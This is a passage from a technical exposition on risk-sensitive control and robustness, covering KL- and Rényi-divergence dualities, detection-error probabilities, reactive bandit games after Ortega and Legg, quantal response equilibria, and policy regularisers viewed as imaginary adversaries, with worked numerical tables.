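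Most work after Whittle used models without randomness. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) restored randomness to the models and limited the adversary by KL divergence. Hansen and colleagues describe their own result on converting such a limit into a penalty as essentially the same as a theorem in that paper. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000) studied the robustness of risk-sensitive control. *Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) reviews the resulting design method for linear systems. Hansen and Sargent (1995) had already added discounting, which economic models need.

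In 2026, researchers extended the link in several directions. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, connect risk sensitivity to a generalisation of the KL divergence. The *Rényi divergence* of order r is

D_r(P‖Q) = [1/(r − 1)] log Σ P(x) [P(x) / Q(x)]^(r − 1),

for positive r other than 1, and it approaches the KL divergence as r approaches 1. A higher order penalises P more heavily for giving probability to outcomes that Q makes rare.

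Kataoka and colleagues start with the paths that a system would follow without control and multiply the probability of each path by a factor proportional to exp(−cost/λ), which gives a target distribution in which low-cost paths are more likely. The controller then minimizes the Rényi divergence of order r = 1 − λβ between the system's path distribution and this target. They prove that this problem is equivalent to risk-sensitive control, where orders above 1 correspond to risk aversion and orders below 1 to risk seeking. Multiplying the control that solves the divergence problem by r gives the risk-sensitive control. The divergence in this result restrains the controller, whereas the KL penalty in the older result restrains the adversary.

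The equivalence holds only if the control and the noise act on the system through the same channels, and if the weight on control effort matches the noise. In one dimension, with a control of unit strength, let κ be the noise variance times the weight on control effort. The matching condition gives r = 1/(1 + βκ). For κ = 1, β = −0.5 gives order 2 and β = 0.5 gives order 2/3. As β falls towards −1, the order goes to infinity, and agents more risk-averse than that have no corresponding Rényi problem. The result extends a discrete-time version that Ito and Kashima published in 2024. One hoped-for use is in controllers that work by sampling simulated paths, but the paper leaves solution methods to later work and reports no trials on a controlled system.

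The paper by Rosas and colleagues derives the KL-penalized adversary, the CVaR adversary and several related results from one set of conditions on how an agent combines rewards over time. It acknowledges that each of these dualities was already known.

The most practical of the 2026 results concerns learning. In *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026) study an agent that learns from a single stretch of experience to minimise a risk-sensitive average cost over an unlimited run. They show that the amount of experience it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much. Because of the duality, the guarantee also covers the worst case against an adversary penalised by KL divergence, although the agent trains only in the ordinary environment and needs no simulator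 of the adversary. Mirza and colleagues assume, among other things, that under any fixed policy the system can get from every state to every other and does not settle into a regular cycle. This excludes systems that can break permanently, even though breakdowns are a common reason for wanting a robust policy.

### How strong the adversary should be

The duality leaves β for the modeller to choose. One option is to infer it from the agent's choices between gambles with known odds, as in ordinary studies of risk aversion. Another is to treat β as a measure of doubt about the model and consider which alternative models the data have not ruled out. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent take the second approach in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, using a statistical theory of detection to decide how much model error an agent should fear.

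Their measure is the *detection-error probability*. Suppose a statistician has a record of a certain length and must choose between the reference model and the worst-case model for a given β, picking whichever makes the record more likely. The statistician may choose the worst-case model when the reference model is true, or the reverse. The detection-error probability is the average of the chances of these two mistakes. It is 50% when the models are identical and close to zero when the data would almost certainly have exposed the adversary.

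In the betting example, the reference chance of heads is 0.6 and the worst-case chance at β = −1 is 0.5505. The table shows how often the statistician would confuse the two, and which β would keep the error at 20%:

| Flips on record | Detection error at β = −1 | β for a 20% error | Stake at that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | about −5 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 6% | about −0.36 | 15% |

An agent with a short record must allow for the possibility that its edge is almost zero. With ten times as much data, it can bet most of what it would bet if it fully trusted its estimate.

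Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, apply this method to asset prices. They reinterpret the risk-aversion parameter in an earlier model by Tallarini as doubt about how consumption grows, and find that plausible detection-error probabilities come close to accounting for market prices of risk. They also find that the same detection-error probability leads to virtually identical asset prices in two different models of consumption growth. This supports holding the detection-error probability fixed across problems and letting β vary, since β values are not comparable across problems.

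With unlimited data, a statistician could detect any lasting distortion of the coin, and the agent's doubts would fade. Hansen and colleagues prevent this in their long-run models by discounting the nats that the adversary uses in the future. The adversary can then maintain a distortion that a statistician would detect in an infinitely long record but might miss in a finite one. They have in mind an agent too impatient to wait for enough data to resolve its doubts.

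Detection error puts β on a scale that a person can judge, but the 20% target is still a choice, and a designer facing severe losses might want a lower one. The method also assumes that past data are informative about the future. If an opponent starts to tamper only once the agent places large bets, the agent cannot predict this from a thousand earlier flips without tampering.

### Events that the model rules out

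A KL-limited adversary can make unlikely events likely, but it cannot make an event possible if the reference model gives it zero probability, because the divergence would be infinite. Suppose the agent loses 100 if the coin lands on its edge. If the model gives the edge zero probability, the coin is still worth 0.283 at β = −2, and no increase in |β| will protect the agent against the edge. If the model gives it a probability of one in a billion, the coin is worth −89.6. A difference in probability that a modeller may consider negligible therefore determines whether the agent is unprotected or refuses almost any bet. CVaR also gives no protection against events with zero probability in the model, since multiplying zero by k still gives zero.

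The restriction on the adversary is less obvious in continuous time. Hansen and colleagues model the state as drifting and fluctuating at random. Their adversary must keep the KL divergence finite, so it can change the drift but not the size of the fluctuations. Even a short continuous record would reveal that size exactly, so any model with a different size has infinite KL divergence from the original. Planning against this adversary therefore gives no protection against having underestimated volatility.

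The same gap affects an agent trained in an imperfect simulator. If the simulator draws a floor's friction from between 0.4 and 0.8, a KL-limited adversary can make 0.4 more common but can never produce 0.35. An adversary limited by the *Wasserstein distance* can produce values outside the simulator's range. This distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Shifting 10% of the probability from a friction of 0.4 to one of 0.35 takes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 units of effort. If a policy's payoff changes by at most L per unit of friction, an adversary with a Wasserstein budget of 0.005 can lower the expected payoff by at most 0.005 × L, even if it uses friction values that the simulator never produced.

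A Wasserstein set therefore favours policies whose payoffs change gently as conditions change. The designer has to specify how far apart any two outcomes are, which is natural for friction but much harder for something such as another driver's intentions. The exponential certainty equivalent no longer gives the worst case, so the agent generally has to solve the adversary's problem another way.

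## Environments that react to the agent's strategy

The friend and the foe with the two boxes respond to the agent's strategy, so the agent can account for their response when choosing its policy. The adversary behind a certainty equivalent, by contrast, is imaginary, and nothing the agent does changes the real odds of the gamble. Ortega and Legg model environments that respond to the agent as a game in which each player starts from a prior strategy and is penalized for departing from it. A single number, the environment's inverse temperature β, sets how hostile or friendly the environment is, from a powerful foe to a powerful friend.

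### One objective for two players

The agent chooses a strategy P(X) over its actions x, and the environment chooses a strategy P(Z) over its own actions z. Each chooses once. Their prior strategies are Q(X) and Q(Z), and both choices enter the same objective:

J = Σ P(x) P(z) U(x, z) − (1/α) D(P(X)‖Q(X)) − (1/β) D(P(Z)‖Q(Z)).

The first term is the agent's expected utility, and the other two are penalties for deviating from the priors. The agent always maximises J. When β is positive, the environment also maximises J, and its penalty limits how much it can help. When β is negative, the environment minimises J, and its penalty adds to J, just as the imaginary adversary's penalty added to the value of a gamble.

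The size of β sets how strongly the environment reacts to the agent's strategy. At β = 0 it does not react. It approaches the perfect friend of the two-box game as β goes to plus infinity, and the perfect foe as β goes to minus infinity. The agent's α works as it did for a single decision-maker, and a very large α makes the agent fully rational.

Each player's best response to the other is a Gibbs distribution:

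P(x) ∝ Q(x) exp(α Σ P(z) U(x, z)), summed over z,

P(z) ∝ Q(z) exp(β Σ P(x) U(x, z)), summed over x.

Like the friend and the foe, the environment responds to the whole policy P(X). An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Ortega and Legg prove that at least one always exists, because the two best responses define a continuous map from a closed, convex set of strategy pairs to itself, and by Brouwer's theorem such a map sends some pair to itself. Against a foe, the value of J is also the same whichever player moves first, because both can randomise.

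In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, a player who randomises is indifferent between the actions it uses. Here the player is indifferent after subtracting the charge. For the agent, the *net payoff* of action x is

α Σ P(z) U(x, z) − log [P(x) / Q(x)],

and in equilibrium it is the same for every action the agent uses. This follows directly from the Gibbs formula, where log [P(x) / Q(x)] equals α times the expected payoff of x minus a constant. The same holds for the environment with β in place of α.

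### Four bandits

A *bandit* is a slot machine with several arms. In Ortega and Legg's first experiment, a two-armed bandit secretly assigns a reward of 1 to one arm in every round, starting from the prior (0.4, 0.6). They compare tossing a fair coin to choose the arm in each of 1,000 rounds with pulling arm one 500 times and then arm two 500 times. Either way, the agent uses each arm about half the time.

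When the agent is certain to pull arm one, the bandit puts the reward there with probability 0.4e^β / (0.4e^β + 0.6). Swapping 0.4 and 0.6 gives the formula for arm two. Ortega and Legg simulated the rounds, but the averages below are calculated exactly from the model for the fixed order.

| Bandit | β | Average on arm one | Average on arm two | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 0.644 | 0.803 | 0.724 |
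| Indifferent | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.197 | 0.356 | 0.276 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.126 |

An agent that chooses by tossing a coin averages 0.5 with all four bandits. Its chance of winning is one half wherever the reward is, so the bandit gains nothing by moving the reward and stays at its prior.

The two arms' averages also show that the bandit reacts to the agent's strategy. If it did not, they would add up to 1, because exactly one arm holds the reward in every round. With the fixed order, they add up to 1.447 for the friendly bandit and 0.553 for the one with β = −1.

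These results assume that the bandit's rewards can depend on which half of the experiment it is in. If they could depend only on how often the agent uses each arm, the fixed order would be equivalent to the coin, because both use the arms equally often, and it would also average 0.5.

### The charge as a limit on information

Ortega and Legg relate the KL divergences to the information the players receive. Suppose both players see some background information before they choose, and P(X) and P(Z) are the strategies they adopt after seeing it. Averaged over everything they might have seen, each KL divergence becomes a *mutual information*, which measures how closely a player's choice depends on what it saw. The inverse temperatures then control how much information can reach each player.

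For example, suppose a foe that doesn't know which of two boxes the agent will open puts the reward in either one with probability one half. To always put the reward in the box the agent doesn't open, the foe must learn the agent's choice, which takes log 2 = 0.693 nats, or one bit, of information. If its channel carries less than that, it will sometimes put the reward in the box the agent opens.

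The correspondence is exact only if a player's prior equals the average of the strategies it adopts. The bandits only approximately meet this condition. At β = −1, the bandit fills arm one with probability 0.197 in one half of the experiment and 0.644 in the other, which averages 0.421 instead of the prior's 0.4. The discrepancy adds only 0.0009 nats to an average divergence of 0.108, so the channel is a good description here, but it could be misleading when the prior is far from the environment's usual behaviour.

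### When it pays to randomise

Suppose the agent is fully rational, so that its own charge vanishes. Let V(z) = Σ P(x) U(x, z) be its average payoff when the environment chooses z. The foe then faces the same problem as the imaginary adversary of the previous section, with V in place of the payoff of a gamble. The agent's best policy therefore maximises the certainty equivalent

C = −(1/|β|) log Σ Q(z) exp(−|β| V(z)).

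The exponential is applied after averaging over the agent's own randomisation, so randomising can reduce how much V varies with z. If the agent always pulls arm two, V is 0 or 1, depending on where the reward is. If it pulls arm one with probability 0.3, V is 0.3 or 0.7. The average under the bandit's prior falls from 0.6 to 0.54, but the foe has much less to gain by moving the reward.

If the exponential applied to each separate payoff U(x, z), mixing would not help. The sum inside the logarithm would then be an average of the sums for the two arms, so the agent could do no better than always pulling the better arm. That formula would suit an adversary that could tamper with both the agent's coin and the reward.

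In the two-armed bandit, let p be the probability of pulling arm one. The best policy minimises 0.4 exp(−|β|p) + 0.6 exp(−|β|(1 − p)), which gives

p = 1/2 − (log 1.5) / (2|β|),

or p = 0 if this is negative. The agent pulls only arm two until |β| exceeds log 1.5 = 0.405. Below that threshold, the foe is too weak to make arm two worse than arm one, even when the agent always pulls it. Calculated values are:

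| β | Probability of arm one |
|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.095 |
| −1 | 0.297 |
| −2 | 0.399 |
| −10 | 0.480 |

As β goes to minus infinity, p tends to 0.5, which is the maximin policy. Always using this policy would be overcautious in a weakly hostile environment. At β = −0.2, for example, always pulling arm two yields 0.551 in the model, compared with 0.5 for the maximin policy.

The equilibrium at β = −1 also illustrates the indifference result. The bandit fills each arm half the time. Its net payoff is −0.297 − log(0.5 / 0.4) for arm one and −0.703 − log(0.5 / 0.6) for arm two, both of which equal −0.520.

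### Equilibrium and commitment

An agent that maximises J does not necessarily maximise its reward. At β = −1, the equilibrium value of J is 0.520, but the agent wins only half the time. The remaining 0.020 is the foe's penalty for moving from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), which J counts as value to the agent even though the agent never receives it.

This affects which policy looks best. Suppose the agent commits itself to a policy, and the bandit with β = −1 then responds to it. The model gives:

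| Probability of arm one | Bandit fills arm one | Actual reward | Foe's charge | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.356 | 0.121 | 0.477 |
| 0.297 (equilibrium) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.520 |
| 0.40 | 0.449 | 0.510 | 0.005 | 0.515 |
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

Committing to arm one with probability 0.40 earns 0.510, slightly more than the equilibrium policy. The hostile bandit reacts less to this policy, so it keeps more of its original bias towards arm two, which benefits the agent. The policy is not an equilibrium, because an agent that could deviate unnoticed would pull arm two every time and earn 0.551. If the bandit expected this, it would move the reward and the agent would earn only 0.356.

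The right policy depends on how the environment learns about the agent. If the environment observes or reliably predicts the agent's policy, the agent can commit to a policy and should choose the one that maximises its reward after the environment responds. Ortega and Legg describe the environment as having privileged information about the agent's strategy, from past experience or spying, and this description fits commitment better than equilibrium. An equilibrium policy is the better choice if the environment has to guess and the agent could change its policy without being noticed.

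The calculated difference in reward is small in this bandit. It peaks at about 0.025, at the β where the equilibrium agent starts to mix, and shrinks as the foe gets stronger. The difference in behaviour is larger, since an agent that commits and cares only about reward should start mixing at |β| = 0.203, about half the equilibrium threshold.

### Why spread matters with a friend or a foe

In an ordinary bandit, the best policy is to pull the arm with the highest average payoff, regardless of spread. Ortega and Legg's second experiment tests how this changes when the bandit reacts to the agent's strategy. They use four arms whose payoffs follow truncated, discretized normal distributions. The averages rise in equal steps from −0.2 to 0.2 while the standard deviations fall from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest average is also the most predictable. They fix the agent's α at 30, which makes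 it nearly rational, and vary β from −3 to 3.

Near β = 0, the agent mostly pulls the arm with the highest average. Against a foe it spreads its pulls over several arms. With a friend it returns to a single arm, but as β grows it prefers arms with higher variance.

A simpler version of the model explains all three results. If the payoffs are independent and normal, without truncation, and the agent pulls arm i with probability p_i, then its averaged payoff is also normal. A fully rational agent therefore maximises

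Σ p_i μ_i + (β/2) Σ p_i² σ_i²,

where μ_i is the mean of arm i and σ_i its standard deviation. Squaring the probabilities is what makes spreading attractive against a foe. Splitting the pulls equally between two arms with the same variance halves the second term. For the four arms, the formula gives:

| Mean | Standard deviation | Share of pulls at β = −2 | Value if pulled every time at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
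| −0.20 | 2.00 | 8% | 3.80 |
| −0.07 | 1.67 | 14% | 2.71 |
| 0.07 | 1.33 | 26% | 1.84 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 52% | 1.20 |

At β = −2, the foe lowers each arm's mean in proportion to its variance and to how often the agent pulls it, until all four means equal −0.845. If the agent always pulled the arm with the highest mean, the foe would lower that mean to −1.8. As the foe grows stronger, each arm's share of pulls becomes proportional to 1/σ², regardless of the original means.

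In a friendly environment, the second term is positive, so concentrating the pulls on one arm increases it. A wide distribution also takes fewer nats to shift, so a friendly environment of a given strength can help more when the agent chooses the wide arm. An arm with a poor average record can therefore be the best choice if the environment is friendly.

The untruncated formula has the agent switch directly from the arm with the highest mean to the arm with the highest variance at β = 0.267. Truncation limits how far a friend can raise a payoff, so the switches in Ortega and Legg's simulation need not happen at that value. The simulation builds on the case of normally distributed payoffs, which Ortega, Kim and Lee solved exactly in *Reactive bandits with attitude* (2015). They show that their solution matches the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game in the fully adversarial limit. Their poster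 on the same work also shows the optimal choice switching between arms and ending at the one with the highest variance.

### A classifier whose data react

Ortega and Legg's third experiment applies the model to a simple machine learning task. The agent chooses a straight line that divides 25 points on a square grid into two classes. The environment also chooses a line, which determines the points' labels. Each player has 625 settings for its line, and the payoff is the number of points the agent classifies correctly. The agent's prior gives all its settings equal probability, while the environment's prior gives more probability to labels close to those of one reference line.

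They first let the agent adapt with α = 30 while the environment stays at its prior. The agent's classifier becomes less random and makes fewer mistakes on points far from its dividing line. They use the resulting strategies as the new priors and try four further pairings:

- With the agent fixed and β = −0.1, the environment moves the labels of one class towards the agent's dividing line, which increases the error. This resembles an attack on a classifier that has already finished training.
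- With the agent fixed and β = −1, the environment simply flips the labels, so the agent gets almost everything wrong.
- With α = 10 and β = −1, the agent randomises its classifier slightly, which keeps the environment from flipping all the labels and significantly improves the agent's results.
- With α = 10 and β = 1, both players settle on nearly the same sharp division, and the agent matches almost all the labels.

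The value of β depends on the unit of payoff. Payoffs here go up to 25 instead of 1, so β = −1 corresponds to β = −25 in the two-armed bandit, and β = −0.1 corresponds to β = −2.5. The "slightly adversarial" environment is therefore more hostile than any of the four bandits.

The experiment shows that a small amount of randomness can help a classifier against an opponent that knows its policy but not its random draws. It does not establish this for large neural networks, and Ortega and Legg leave open whether randomising a network's weights would protect it from adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes).

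### Comparison with quantal response equilibrium

Economists had a closely related idea two decades earlier. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes, and each player's beliefs about the others allow for those mistakes. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defined this equilibrium, proved that it exists and fitted it to experimental data. In its most common form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where λ is the player's *precision*. As the errors vanish, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is an exact best response to the others.

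This is Ortega and Legg's best response with an even prior and λ in place of α. A foe with a negative β and payoff U behaves exactly like a player with precision |β| and payoff −U, so with even priors, Ortega and Legg's hostile game is the zero-sum game in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025). The 2025 game rewards each player for the randomness of its strategy instead of penalizing it for departing from a prior, but the two objectives differ only by a constant.

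One player's mistakes change what the other should do, and the effects can be systematic. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, discuss a coin-matching game in which one player wins 10 if both show heads, 2 if both show tails, and 1 otherwise. The other player prefers a mismatch. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player shows heads exactly half the time, however large the prize for heads, because the opponent could exploit any other frequency. In experiments, people choose heads more often. The first player also does so in a quantal response equilibrium, showing heads with a probability of about 0.89 at a precision of 1.

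Quantal response models treat randomness as errors or as influences on payoffs that the researcher cannot see. In Ortega and Legg's model, by contrast, the foe does less harm than it could because it has limited information about the agent, and the agent may randomise even when it makes no errors.

The models also differ when two actions have the same payoff. A standard quantal response player chooses each half the time, whereas Ortega and Legg's player returns to its prior, which may be 40:60. Being able to choose the prior helps describe an environment with known habits, but it makes the model harder to test. Goeree and colleagues discuss a similar criticism, that quantal response models can fit any behaviour if their errors are unrestricted. They answer that the usual restriction, under which errors are independent and have the same distribution for every action, rules out many patterns.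 In Ortega and Legg's model, an unrestricted prior could fit any behaviour with α = β = 0. Testing the model therefore requires separate evidence about the priors, such as how the environment behaves when it can't learn the agent's strategy.

### Computing the equilibrium

The two best responses define the equilibrium but do not by themselves provide a reliable way to find it. Suppose a strong agent and a strong foe take turns jumping straight to their best responses. The agent moves to the box that the foe is filling, the foe fills the other one, and they can continue like this indefinitely. Ortega and Legg also found that simple gradient methods were numerically fragile, especially near α = 0 and β = 0. Their algorithm moves each player only part of the way towards its best response:

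1. Start both players at their priors.
2. For each action x, replace the logarithm of its probability with (1 − η) times the old value plus η times [log Q(x) + α × expected payoff of x]. Here η is a small step size.
3. Rescale the agent's probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. Update the environment in the same way, using β, its own prior and the agent's new strategy.
5. Repeat from the second step until the strategies stop changing.

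*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) uses the same step in different notation, except that both players update simultaneously. The paper calls the prior a "magnet" because it keeps pulling the strategy back. It proves that in zero-sum games, if the steps are small enough, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current strategies shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. This guarantee depends on the penalties for moving away from the magnet, without which the simplest version of the method cycles or diverges.

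The permitted steps can be very small. For the two-box game with α = |β|, the bound is η = 1/(1 + α²), which is 0.0099 at α = 10 and 0.0025 at α = 20. Ortega and Legg use steps of 0.01 and 0.1 in their examples, both above these limits. The theorem therefore does not cover their runs, but they may still succeed because the bound is sufficient, not necessary.

A hostile game has only one equilibrium when α and |β| are finite. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) gives a short proof for a wider class of games, and its idea also works here. If there were two equilibria, comparing the agent's Gibbs formulas at each would give an equation with KL divergences between the agent's two strategies on one side and payoffs on the other. The environment's formulas would give a similar equation. Because the players have opposing goals, adding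 the equations cancels the payoffs and leaves a weighted sum of divergences equal to zero, so the two equilibria must be the same.

### Friends have to coordinate

When the environment is friendly, the payoff terms have the same sign and do not cancel, so the argument fails. Friendly games can have several equilibria, some better than others.

The two-armed bandit with β = 1 and a fully rational agent has three equilibria. If both players settle on arm two, the agent wins 80.3% of the time, and if both settle on arm one, it wins 64.4%. In the third equilibrium, the agent pulls arm one with probability 0.703, the bandit fills each arm half the time, and the agent wins half the time. Both players would prefer to be on arm two. But if they are on arm one, an agent that tried arm two without the bandit's knowledge would win only 35.6% of the time, so neither player has a reason to switch alone.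 By calculation, the extra equilibria appear when β exceeds log 1.5 = 0.405, the same strength at which a foe makes the agent start to randomize between arms.

Ortega and Legg define the friendly case as maximising J over both strategies jointly, which selects arm two. An algorithm that looks only for mutual best responses may stop at arm one, where neither player can raise J alone but the two could raise it together. The same difficulty arises in *potential games*, where one shared function captures every player's incentive to change strategy. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) studies such games with a reward for randomness, and the friendly game has the same structure, with J as the shared function.

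One of Ortega and Legg's examples shows that the result can depend arbitrarily on which player updates first. The agent starts with a 90% preference for arm one and the friendly environment with a 90% preference for arm two, with α = β = 10. The arms are equally good, so neither equilibrium is better. In the printed algorithm the agent updates first, so it switches to the environment's preferred arm and both players end up on arm two. By symmetry, both would end up on arm one if the environment updated first.

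Goeree and colleagues analyse a similar problem between people. Each player chooses high or low effort, and everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. With two players, a benefit of 1 per unit of effort and a cost of 0.4, the game has three equilibria. Both players almost certainly choose high effort in the first and low effort in the second, while in the third each chooses high effort about 37% of the time. The third is unstable, so a group that starts above this level tends to move towards high effort, and one that starts below it towards low effort. Adding a third player makes high effort harder to sustain, because a single low choice reduces everyone's benefit.

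Goeree and colleagues add that enough noise can eliminate the high-effort equilibrium. With their numbers, this happens with three players at precisions below about 5.3. With two players, the low-effort equilibrium disappears instead, at precisions below about 6.9, because high effort is the better reply to a partner who chooses at random.

An agent also needs to know roughly how friendly or hostile its environment is. Suppose the agent plays the equilibrium policy for a hostile bandit (β = −1), but the bandit is friendly (β = 1). The agent wins 57.8% of the time, when it could have won 80.3% by always pulling arm two. If it always pulls arm two against the hostile bandit, it wins 35.6% of the time instead of 50%. In this bandit, treating a friend as a foe lowers the win rate by 22.5 percentage points, more than the 14.4 points lost by treating a foe as a friend.

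## What a regularised policy is protected against

The foe in Ortega and Legg's game actually changes the reward. Engineers often train agents with the same KL penalty when they have no opponent in mind, for example to keep a policy close to one that already works, or to keep it exploring. Such a penalty is called a *regulariser*, and it measures how far the agent's policy departs from a *reference policy*. Ortega and Lee showed in 2014 that an agent with a KL regulariser acts as if an imaginary adversary could tamper with its rewards. Their result can be used to work out which errors in the reward the policy can withstand.

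### An adversary that taxes actions

Let π(x) be the probability that the agent takes action x, π₀(x) the probability under the reference policy, and U(x) the reward. The agent maximises

Σ π(x) U(x) − (1/α) D(π‖π₀).

Now suppose that an adversary sees the policy and subtracts a cost C(x) from the reward of each action. A negative cost is a bonus. The adversary chooses the costs that minimise

Σ π(x) [U(x) − C(x)] + (1/α) [Σ π₀(x) exp(αC(x)) − 1].

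The first part is the agent's average reward after the adversary's changes. The rest is a penalty on the adversary, which grows exponentially with each amount it subtracts from the reward. Adding to the reward at x reduces the penalty, but never by more than π₀(x)/α.

Setting the derivative with respect to each C(x) to zero gives π(x) = π₀(x) exp(αC(x)), so the adversary's best costs are

C(x) = (1/α) log [π(x) / π₀(x)].

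The adversary lowers the reward for actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises it for those that the agent takes less often. The charge for these changes is zero because the probabilities π(x) add up to one, and the agent's average reward falls by (1/α) D(π‖π₀). This gives the regularised objective, so an agent that prepares for this adversary chooses the same policy as an agent with a KL penalty.

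The step from penalty to adversary uses *convex conjugacy*, which rewrites a function that curves upwards as the highest of a family of straight lines. Each set of costs defines one line, Σ π(x) C(x) minus the charge, and the KL penalty at π is the height of the highest line there. The agent subtracts the penalty, so the maximum over costs becomes a minimum. Ortega and Lee also apply the method to other penalties. Without a penalty, the adversary has no power, and a penalty that is quadratic in the policy, as in portfolio theory, gives an adversary with a quadratic charge. Their scaling of the exponential charge shifts every cost by the same constant, which does not affect the policy.

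### Why the agent ends up indifferent

When the agent uses its best policy, the Gibbs distribution, the adversary's costs leave every action with the same reward. This follows from the Gibbs formula, as it did for the net payoffs in Ortega and Legg's game. Ortega and Lee prove it by contradiction. If one action had a lower reward than the others after costs, the agent would stop taking it. The adversary could then keep raising a bonus on that action, because doing so would reduce the charge without benefiting the agent, until the action had a higher reward than the others.

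Suppose action A pays 1, action B pays 0, the reference policy is a fair coin and α = 2. The adversary's best reply to several policies is:

| Probability of A | A's reward after costs | B's reward after costs | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.832 | 0.255 | 0.659 |
| 0.881 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 0.95 | 0.679 | 1.151 | 0.703 |
| 1 | 0.653 | no upper limit | 0.653 |

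The best policy chooses A with probability 0.881 and B with probability 0.119. The adversary responds by lowering A's reward by 0.283 and raising B's by 0.717, so both actions give a reward of 0.717.

The value of 0.717 is also the value of a fair coin to an agent with β = 2 who assumes that a friend tilts the coin towards winning. Here the agent tilts its own choice towards A, and this optimism is justified because it controls its own actions. It is cautious about the rewards, not about the odds of events outside its control. The value is more than the 0.5 that the reference policy earns, but less than the 0.881 that the agent earns if nobody tampers. The difference between 0.881 and 0.717 is the KL penalty of 0.164, which is also the average reward that the adversary takes away.

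### Which reward changes the guarantee covers

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replace the charge with a limit. Their adversary may use any costs for which

Σ π₀(x) exp(αC(x)) ≤ 1.

The policy's average reward is at least the value of the regularised objective for every reward function that such costs can produce. The regularised policy maximises this guaranteed level, so it is the maximin policy for these reward functions.

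In the two-action example, the policy is guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.717, but only for some changes to the rewards. Because the exponential curves upwards, the limit implies that Σ π₀(x) C(x) cannot be positive, so no covered change lowers the reference policy's average reward. The guarantee therefore applies when the original reward was too high for the actions the agent favours and too low for others, but not when it was too high for every action. Even subtracting 0.01 from both rewards is not covered. Cutting A's reward to 0.8 while B's stays at 0 is also not covered, and it lowers the policy's average reward to 0.705, below the guarantee.

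The limit also depends on how often the reference policy takes an action. No single reward can fall by more than (1/α) log [1/π₀(x)]. At α = 2 this is 0.347 for an action that the reference policy takes half the time, and 2.30 for one that it takes 1% of the time. The regulariser therefore protects more against overestimated rewards for actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

In an MDP, the limit applies separately in each state, and an action's value includes the discounted value of what follows it. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, under the best policy, the worst-case reduction in an action's reward equals its *advantage*, which is the action's value minus the state's value. In the example, the advantages are 1 − 0.717 = 0.283 and 0 − 0.717 = −0.717. Reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate advantages, so an engineer can use those estimates to see which reward errors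 a trained policy is protected against.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. With weak regularisation, the policy is nearly deterministic and the adversary can change little. With strong regularisation, the policy withstands larger cuts in reward, but its guaranteed value is lower. They confirm that each policy is optimal by checking that all moves from a given square have the same value once the adversary has changed the rewards.

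With penalties other than KL, the agent may not be indifferent between actions after the worst-case change. Brekelmans and colleagues study a family of divergences in which KL has order 1. The divergence of order 2 is half of [Σ π(x)²/π₀(x) − 1], and it can lead the agent to drop an action completely. In their example, two actions have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the reference policy is uniform and the inverse temperature is 10. With the order-2 penalty, the agent always takes the better action. After the worst-case change, that action's reward is 1.05 and the other's is 0.95, so the agent still prefers it. With a KL penalty and the same settings, the agent takes the worse action about 5% of the time, and both actions have a reward of 1.036 after the change.

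### The dispute over stronger regularisation

*Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning rewards an agent for randomness by adding (1/α) times the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(x) log π(x), to the average reward. This bonus differs from a KL penalty with a uniform reference only by a constant, so it leads to the same policies. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) show in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that these policies are robust to certain reward changes. But they conclude in an appendix that putting more weight on entropy shrinks the set of rewards covered, which they call somewhat surprising.

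Brekelmans and colleagues trace this conclusion to a missing reference policy. Eysenbach and Levine's condition on the costs is Σ exp(αC(x)) ≤ 1, without π₀(x). With two or more actions, zero costs violate it, so the set leaves out the original reward. The worst-case change then raises every reward. In the two-action example at α = 2, it raises A's reward by 0.063 and B's by 1.063. Including π₀(x) brings the original reward back into the set, and the set then grows with stronger regularisation, which means a smaller α:

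| α | Probability of A | Guaranteed average, KL version | Guaranteed average, entropy version | Largest cut to A's reward, KL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 1.313 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.717 | 1.063 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.863 | 1.001 | 0.139 |

The two versions describe the same policies and differ only in the level that each policy must reach. Each is correct for its own set, but the KL version is more useful because a designer wants to know what happens when some rewards turn out lower than expected.

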